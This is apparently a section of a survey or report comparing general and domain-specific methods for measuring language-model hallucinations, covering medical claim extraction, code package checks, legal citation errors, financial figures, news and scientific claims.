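Rankings in law, research and medicine agree well, so a model that does badly in one of them will probably do badly in the others. One reason may be that all three test the same skill, citing sources accurately. The configurations also range from very small models to the best of late 2025, which makes many pairs easy to rank. A model's rank in coding is a weaker guide to its rank in the other domains. DeepSeek-Reasoner had the highest rate of all 15 configurations in coding but came ninth in law. Coding also has its own scoring rule, though, so the subject may not be the cause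 of the difference.

The kind of task can matter as much as the subject. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results from FACTS, a Google test of how accurate models' answers are. On short factual questions without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. With search, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%, so the order stayed the same but the gap between first and last shrank from 46 points to 11. In the part of the test that measures groundedness, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, by 69.6% to 69.0%. Subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because the remainder also includes questions the model declined to answer.

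Ravichander and colleagues likewise found that no domain in HALoGEN strongly predicted the others. One possible reason is that facts within a domain such as medicine or coding vary in how well documented they are. In HalluHard's coding questions, 29% of GPT-5's answers about Python contained a hallucination, compared with 63% for Scala, a less widely used language.

Fan and colleagues tested this more closely with 350 short questions from the arts, geography, history, research and science. They found that the field had no clear effect on how often models hallucinated. In the arts and research, however, models hallucinated more about obscure real works than about works made up for the test, which they more often declined to discuss. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains some trace of an obscure work, which makes a model more likely to guess. The test included no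 well-known works, so it can't show how much rates fall for famous subjects.

A single hallucination rate can therefore be used to compare models that answered the same questions with the same settings and scoring, but not to estimate the chance that a particular statement is false in another setting. A law firm that wants to know how often a model's citations will be accurate would learn little from a LongFact rate of 0.7%. HalluHard's legal results are more relevant, but many of the questions come from bar exams and similar collections, and every answer had to cite sources. The firm would get a more useful figure by having lawyers check a random sample of the model's answers to the firm's own questions, using the same search and reasoning settings as in daily work.

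## How do general methods compare with domain-specific fact-checking?

A general method such as VeriScore applies the same steps to a biography, a court brief and a doctor's reply. Domain-specific fact-checking uses units, sources, rules or experts chosen for one field. In medicine, researchers have run both kinds of method on the same answers.

### Advice with conditions

A model following instructions written for biographies might split "If the pain gets worse, call a doctor" into "The pain gets worse" and "You should call a doctor". Neither claim follows from the original sentence, because the pain may never get worse and the advice applies only if it does. VeriScore's prompt avoids this mistake only by excluding all advice.

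When Huang and colleagues ran FActScore's prompt on answers to patients, the model extracted "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon" from a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon". It also extracted "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source could confirm. The prompt for their own method, MedScore, instructs the model to keep conditions, turn commands into statements, and leave out anecdotes and expressions of sympathy. The prompt includes eight worked medical examples and the text around each sentence.

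The comparison used 300 answers from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to questions. A Llama model had first rewritten each answer to explain difficult terms and sound more sympathetic, without changing the advice. Two annotators labelled every claim from three of the answers. A claim was valid if a source could confirm or refute it and if it kept the meaning and conditions of the original sentence, made sense on its own, and did not repeat another claim.

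| Method | Claims from three answers | Valid claims | Share valid | Claims per answer, all 300 | Answers with no claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 18.7% | 28.6 | 0% |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 71.8% | 13.6 | 0% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 90% | 3.9 | 14.67% |

VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims but found the fewest of them. It extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers, although a doctor's reply nearly always contains checkable medical information. On a second collection, of short, often slangy answers from Yahoo, VeriScore found no claims in 54% of answers, and MedScore found none in 10%. Some of those answers had nothing to check, such as one that consisted only of the word "powder".

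Three answers are a very small sample. Even if the claims were independent, VeriScore's 90% could be between about 60% and 98%, which overlaps MedScore's range of 56% to 84%. FActScore's disadvantage is probably too large to be chance. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68, but they applied a definition of validity that Huang and colleagues had written while designing MedScore. The share of answers with no claims is firmer evidence against VeriScore, because it was measured on all 300 answers.

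Filtering out bad claims afterwards doesn't replace better instructions. Huang and colleagues applied Core, which removes repetitive and uninformative claims, to MedScore's 39 claims. It deleted 13, but nine of those were valid, so the share of valid claims hardly changed.

### The same answers, scored from 32% to 95%

Huang and colleagues then scored the claims in four ways. In the first two, GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM, a Llama model trained for medicine, each judged the claims without reference texts. Another model compared the claims with the doctor's original reply in the third, and with passages from medical papers and textbooks in the fourth. The table gives factual precision.

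| Claims from | GPT-4o, from memory | OpenBioLLM, from memory | Doctor's reply | Medical corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

All the scores are for the same answers, except that VeriScore's row leaves out the 44 answers without claims. Changing the extraction method shifts scores measured against the medical corpus by up to 20 points, while MedScore's result shifts by 30 points when the evidence changes.

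The scores against the doctor's reply measure groundedness, and they suggest that the rewriting added little to what the doctors wrote. If the doctors were mostly right, most of the claims should be true, and the much lower score against the medical corpus would come mainly from gaps in the evidence. Huang and colleagues did find that missing passages caused most of the wrong rejections. Some claims were also wrongly accepted, because a claim that had lost its condition could be so general that many passages seemed to support it.

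The medical model was worse than GPT-4o at identifying invalid claims. It accepted most of FActScore's claims, including many invalid ones, while GPT-4o rejected about two thirds. Training a verifier on medical text may improve its medical knowledge without helping it recognise claims that nobody could check.

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) uses questions specific to biomedicine, which GPT-4 wrote from 2,519 biomedical papers. After the researchers removed questions that could not be understood without the source paper, 8,573 remained in 29 categories, such as cardiology and forensic medicine. The rest of the procedure is general. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and a model with web search labels each claim true or false. GPT-4o scored highest of the models tested, at 93.7%.

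DAHL's questions are factual, such as how often a certain malformation occurs in newborns, so conditional advice should be less of a problem. But there is little evidence that the splitting works. Seo and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of claims GPT-4o and a human annotator extracted, but the claims themselves could still differ.

### Looking things up instead of reading

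Medical claims still require a verifier to read and interpret text. In some fields, a program can check a unit by looking it up in an index or comparing it with a complete list. Ravichander and colleagues used such checks wherever they could in HALoGEN, which has 10,923 prompts in nine areas. They collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models. The GPT-4 results are now dated, but they show how much results vary between areas.

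| Area | What the verifier checks | GPT-4's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | Each imported package, in the Python Package Index | 4% |
| Summaries | Each claim, against the original text | 3% |
| Simplified texts | Each claim, against the original text | 5% |
| Biographies | Each claim, against Wikipedia | 13% |
| Yes-or-no questions | The answer, against the known one | 86% |
| Counting questions | Each listed item, against a complete list | 63% |
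| References for false statements | Each title, in Semantic Scholar | 33% |
| Lists of more items than exist | Each listed item, against a complete list | 65% |
| Meetings that never happened | Whether the model describes the meeting | – |

In the last three areas, the model should decline. One prompt asks for references showing that chloroquine can cure coronavirus, and others ask about meetings between people whose lives never overlapped. GPT-4 declined every question about meetings but answered 48% of the requests for references and 39% of the impossible lists. The 33% and 65% rates cover only the answers it gave.

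Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand in each of three areas where HALoGEN relies on a language model to judge. They agreed with 91% of the verdicts on summaries, 92% on simplified texts and 83% on impossible meetings. They consider the package check more accurate because it is a lookup and needs no such judgement.

But even an exact lookup can give the wrong result. HALoGEN counted `rest_framework` as a hallucinated package, although programmers use that name to import a well-known web package that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that some flagged packages have another name in the index. HALoGEN also counted `your_module`, which looks like a placeholder for the user to replace. The lookup also can't detect when a program imports real packages but does the wrong thing. Alpaca, a small 2023 model, imported no invented packages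 but often failed to write a useful program.

The reference check has a similar gap because it confirms only that a paper with the cited title exists, not that the paper supports the statement. When the statement is false, a model can pass the check by citing a real paper that doesn't support it. Ravichander and colleagues leave detecting this error to future work. Fan and colleagues built their judge to catch it by opening the cited source.

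To compare areas, Ravichander and colleagues ranked the models in each by a utility score. When a model should answer, it scores the share of units in its answer that are correct, or zero if it declines. When it should decline, it scores one for declining and zero for answering. The rankings for summaries and simplified texts agreed closely, but the ranking for biographies only partly predicted the others.

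RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest hallucination rate of all 14 models on yes-or-no questions, at 39%, and the second-highest on biographies, at 68%. The design of the questions may explain this difference better than their subject does. The correct answer is "yes" for every question about prime numbers and "no" for every question about senators and flight routes, so a model's tendency to agree or disagree could affect its rate as much as its knowledge does. The differences HALoGEN found between domains are therefore partly differences between kinds of question.

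### A real case can be the wrong authority

In law, confirming that a cited case exists is even weaker evidence that an answer is accurate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the companies behind the two main US legal databases. One company had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

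Their best example concerns abortion law. The US Supreme Court adopted the "undue burden" standard for judging abortion restrictions in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, then overruled *Casey* in 2022. When asked about the current standard, Lexis+ AI gave the old one and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the *Casey* standard and has not been overruled. A program that looks up the citation would accept it. So would a verifier that compares the answer with the text of *Reynolds*, and even one that checks whether a later court overruled *Reynolds*. Finding the error requires checking whether *Casey*, on which *Reynolds* relies, is still good law.

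In another answer, Lexis+ AI cited a real case as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Another judge wrote the opinion.

Magesh and colleagues judge whether each answer is correct and whether its citations support it. An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information. A correct answer is "misgrounded" if it cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Incorrect and misgrounded answers count as hallucinations. A correct answer without a citation counts as incomplete.

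This is a stricter definition of groundedness than the usual one. If a tool retrieves a ruling from the wrong state and reports it accurately, its answer is grounded in the retrieved text, but Magesh and colleagues would still call it misgrounded because the ruling doesn't govern the question.

They also argue that legal opinions are not atomic facts. Judges build on earlier judgments, so the answer to a question may be spread over several cases from different years. Which rule applies can depend on the place, the date and special conditions, and two passages with nearly the same wording may not both apply. Sometimes no existing case settles the question. Splitting an answer into short claims is likely to remove the details that determine whether a rule applies.

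Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions, published them before running the test, and reviewed the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) puts GPT-4's rate in the same study at 43% and dates the tools to May 2024. These rates are per answer, and rates per claim would be much lower.

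The products have changed since, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the figures. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. One brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that lawyers still have to check the tool's output.

### Can a program check legal citations?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI can do this checking. They drew up five types of error from real court filings:

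- The case doesn't exist.
- The case name and the reference belong to different cases.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation doesn't appear in the case.
- The case doesn't support the statement.

The dataset combines 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, half of them with these errors planted, and 300 model-written summaries of what a court decided. Of its 4,499 citations, 1,107 contain an error. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal search, caught 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 of 55.0%. If both figures describe the same citations, its precision was about 41%, meaning that nearly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

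Some of those false alarms may be real mistakes by the lawyers, because the agent also found errors in other briefs that predate language models. Even so, a clerk who followed up every warning would spend much of their time checking sound citations.

GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but it was weakest on wrong page numbers, catching 52.8%. The task was difficult partly because page numbers and some judgments are available mainly through paid databases. A checker limited to free sources would do worse whichever method it followed. The agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or more than four per citation.

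The simplest legal check gives the lowest hallucination rates. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents and counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name. The rate was around 25% for early models, 1.23% for a GPT-4o version from 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. HalluHard's legal rates are much higher, partly because it checks what the source contains. Liu and colleagues didn't check this, so they call their figures a lower bound.

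Other projects add verdicts based on legal rules. *CaseFacts* (2026) uses "overruled" alongside the usual "supported" and "refuted". To give that verdict, a program has to find both the old case and the later one that overruled it. This suits the *Casey* example well, but the collection covers only 3,299 US Supreme Court cases and uses expert summaries instead of full opinions.

### Figures, units and dates

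A general verifier can easily overlook small details that matter in finance. Suppose a company's annual report gives revenue of $4,180 million for the fiscal year ending in June 2025. A summary that gives "$4.2 billion in fiscal 2025" is correct. "$4.2 million", "€4.2 billion" and "$4.2 billion in the first half of 2025" are all wrong, although most of the words match. A specialised program can convert the figures to the same unit, currency and period, then compare them within a fixed margin for rounding.

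Such a program works only if it finds the figures. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort invented figures by how hard they are to detect:

| Level | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for a pattern of characters |
| Number without a currency | "growth of 11%" | Find the number and compare it with the source |
| Quantity without a number | "maintained stable debt levels" | Interpret the sentence |

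Three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters summarised 240 financial texts. The original model invented currency amounts in 5.4% of its summaries. The rate was 82.5% after training on financial writing and 90.8% after further training on financial questions and arithmetic. The trained models often inserted the same stock phrases, such as "USD 3.3 billion", whatever the text was about.

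Currency amounts are the easiest of the three to detect, so a simple rule for them would have exposed this failure. But that rule would have missed the numbers without a currency, which the model trained only on financial writing invented in 34.6% of its summaries. It would also have missed invented quantities without numbers, which Li and Liu found in 3.8%. That last rate is probably the least certain, because a vague phrase like "stable debt levels" is the hardest to judge.

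The study used one small model and fairly little training data. It gives reason not to assume that training a model for a field makes it more reliable there, but it provides little evidence about large financial models.

### What is true in the news today?

In news, the right answer also changes over time. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals wrote standards for judging answers about politics and current events. Specialists applied these standards to about 2,500 items, and the researchers adjusted AI judges to agree with the specialists as closely as possible. About 500 of the test's 3,135 prompts change every month.

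NewsBench extracts claims in much the same way as the general methods but uses different rules to judge them. The judge is given the date of the answer, so a claim that was true when the model wrote it still counts as true. It may call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and it resolves ambiguous claims in the model's favor. VeriScore resolves them against the model, so the same answer could score much better under NewsBench's rule.

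Even with written standards, the specialists often disagreed. On about 300 test claims, their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.39. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly see a legitimacy problem in the UN Security Council. In such cases, the specialists mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about how strictly to read the words. A senior expert then settled each dispute.

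The AI judge had a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the settled labels and rejected too many true claims. With that judge, four models from spring 2026 got these results:

| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

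The judge disagreed with about a quarter of the settled labels. If it had rejected true claims that often in the main test, no model could have had a rate below 1%, so the labelled claims must have been much harder than ordinary ones. The judge's accuracy on ordinary claims remains uncertain. The large gap between GPT-5.5 and the others is more informative than the exact rates, but the judge ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it may be more likely to accept GPT-5.5's claims about the news.

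Wilde and colleagues score the quality of cited sources separately. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources but had the highest share of false claims, which would be hard to see in a single combined score.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has people judge chatbots' answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied across the UK.

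A general method could easily miss the second error. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that voters need photo identification for local elections. That is true in England, and the first search results may well confirm it. It is wrong for a user in Scotland, but only someone who knows that the rules differ would think to check. Asking daily also revealed day-to-day changes, which a single test can't detect.

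### General detectors on scientific claims

The methods described so far check each claim against evidence. A trained detector also depends on the examples it learned from, and SHAM-Bench showed that its accuracy can fall even when it moves from one collection of summaries to another. Scientific claims are a more extreme case of this problem.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a small model on HaluEval, a general collection in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers. They then tested it on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with research abstracts.

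| Detector | Test | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HaluEval | HaluEval | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| Trained on HaluEval | SciFact | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | SciFact | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on SciFact | SciFact | 0.627 | 0.808 |

On SciFact, the general detector had an accuracy of 34.9% and an F1 of 0.517. A detector that flagged all 106 test claims would get the same scores if 37 of them were false. The AUROC shows that the general detector kept almost none of its original ability, although the F1 may suggest that it kept half.

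The change of subject is only part of the explanation. On HaluEval's questions and answers, removing the source text lowered the detector's F1 only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector could apparently recognise many of ChatGPT's invented answers without checking them against the source. SciFact's claims come from experts rather than ChatGPT, so this ability did not help there.

PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, did best after training on just 484 SciFact examples. A general model trained on the same examples had an AUROC of only 0.582. PubMedBERT's lead is larger than the margin of error on its AUROC, which is about nine points because the test set is small. Knowledge of biomedical language evidently helped. But Obeso and colleagues' probes did no worse on medical questions, so a drop this large isn't inevitable.

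Scientific claims are hard to check even with specialised training. In SciHal, a 2025 competition, programs had to decide whether research abstracts supported, contradicted or left open a claim by an AI research assistant. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, in which three small models trained for the task voted on each claim. Its F1 was 0.60. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 with a prompt alone, and GPT-4o scored 0.43.

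DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.49 to 0.44 when it was told to split each claim into parts before judging it. The model would find one unsupported detail and reject the whole claim, while the experts who labelled the data often accepted a claim if its overall meaning was right.

Schopf and colleagues found that those labels were inconsistent, with nearly identical claims labelled differently. The organisers had also chosen test claims on which an expert and a language model disagreed. The trained models may have scored higher partly because they learned the experts' labelling habits. If so, their lead over the prompted models overstates how much better they are at checking scientific claims.

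### The case against specialised checks

Specialised checks catch errors that general methods miss, but they have several drawbacks:

| | General method | Domain-specific checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A claim or a marked span | Whatever the field can check, such as a package, a page reference, a figure with its unit or a whole legal answer |
| Evidence | Wikipedia or web search | A package index, case-law database, company report or medical corpus |
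| Expertise | Needed mainly to test the method | Needed to write the rules, and often to judge the answers |
| Cost | Model calls and searches for every claim | Almost nothing for a lookup, a great deal for expert review, plus the work of building and updating the rules |
| Typical miss | A lost condition, an overruled case or a wrong unit | Any error outside the rules, such as a real package used for the wrong purpose |

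Expert review limits how much a project can cover. Magesh and colleagues had to enter every question by hand and read long legal answers, and they covered 202 questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed only four assistants. VeriScore can process thousands of claims without anyone reading them, even if its verdicts are worse.

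Domain-specific checkers also can't check claims outside their domain. HALoGEN's package check works only for Python, although Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5 hallucinated more in Scala. CaseFacts doesn't cover state law. A hospital that built a checker for drug doses would still need another way to check the rest of an answer.

The rules also need updating as developers add and rename packages, courts overrule cases, and governments change who is entitled to what. A list of valid cases from 2021 would still approve the *Casey* standard, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Web search stays somewhat current, though it may return old pages. NewsBench replaces about a sixth of its prompts every month, which keeps it current but makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved or the questions have become easier.

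Specialised scores are hard to compare between fields, too. GPT-4 hallucinated 4% of its packages and 13% of its biography claims, but these rates don't show that it was three times as reliable at programming, because a package name is a different unit from a claim and the two checks miss different kinds of error. If a model had a lower hallucination rate under NewsBench than under MedScore, NewsBench's lenient rule might account for the entire difference.

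Finally, agreement among the news specialists was low and the SciHal labels were inconsistent, so expert judgment is an imperfect standard. A general method that disagrees with one expert might well agree with another.

### Keeping the procedure and replacing the parts

Few projects have to choose only one approach. A general procedure can keep the same steps (extracting claims, finding evidence, judging and counting) while some of its parts change with the field. Huang and colleagues released MedScore in this form, so users can swap the instructions, corpus or model. They recommend listing the errors that occur in one's own texts, then adapting the parts that cause them.

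The examples above call for different replacements. Medical advice needs new extraction instructions, because if extraction drops a claim's condition, no corpus can restore it. Finance can often keep the extraction step but needs a verifier that compares units and periods. News needs a date for every claim and a rule for ambiguous ones. Law needs access to judgments and a step that checks whether later courts have overruled the cases an answer relies on.

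Some replacements take little effort. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) adds three checks to an ordinary prompt for verifying legal citations. The model must confirm that any quoted words appear in the cited text, that the cited page itself supports the statement, not just the case as a whole, and that the page supports the specific claim rather than only discussing the same area of law. The last check would help in almost any field, since Fan and colleagues' judge also has to distinguish a source on the right topic from one that supports the claim.

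Adapting one part of a method can also help on texts that the adaptation was not designed for. Huang and colleagues wrote MedScore's instructions for the Reddit answers and applied them unchanged to the Yahoo answers, in which people had already marked the passages that gave causes, suggestions or information. About 65% of MedScore's claims followed from such passages, compared with 82% for VeriScore and 60% for FActScore. After a penalty for checkable answers with no extracted claims, MedScore scored 63%, FActScore 60% and VeriScore 47%. Whether MedScore or VeriScore ranks higher depends on the size of the penalty, which Huang and colleagues chose. A user who cares only about whether the extracted claims follow from the marked passages would still prefer VeriScore.

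Each specialised component needs to be tested against the general one it replaces, because it can perform worse, as OpenBioLLM did at rejecting invalid medical claims. The test also needs labels from specialists. MedScore's claims scored 63% when checked against the medical corpus and 93% when checked against the doctors' replies, and neither score alone is enough to determine how many of the claims are true.

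Adapting parts of a general method to each field makes scores less comparable. A project can reduce this problem by scoring a sample from every field twice, once with the unchanged method and once with the adapted one. The unchanged method provides a common basis for comparing models, while the adapted one better estimates the errors that matter in each field. If the two methods rank the models differently, specialists can read the claims on which the verdicts conflict. In medicine, they could begin with the 44 answers in which VeriScore found no claims to check.
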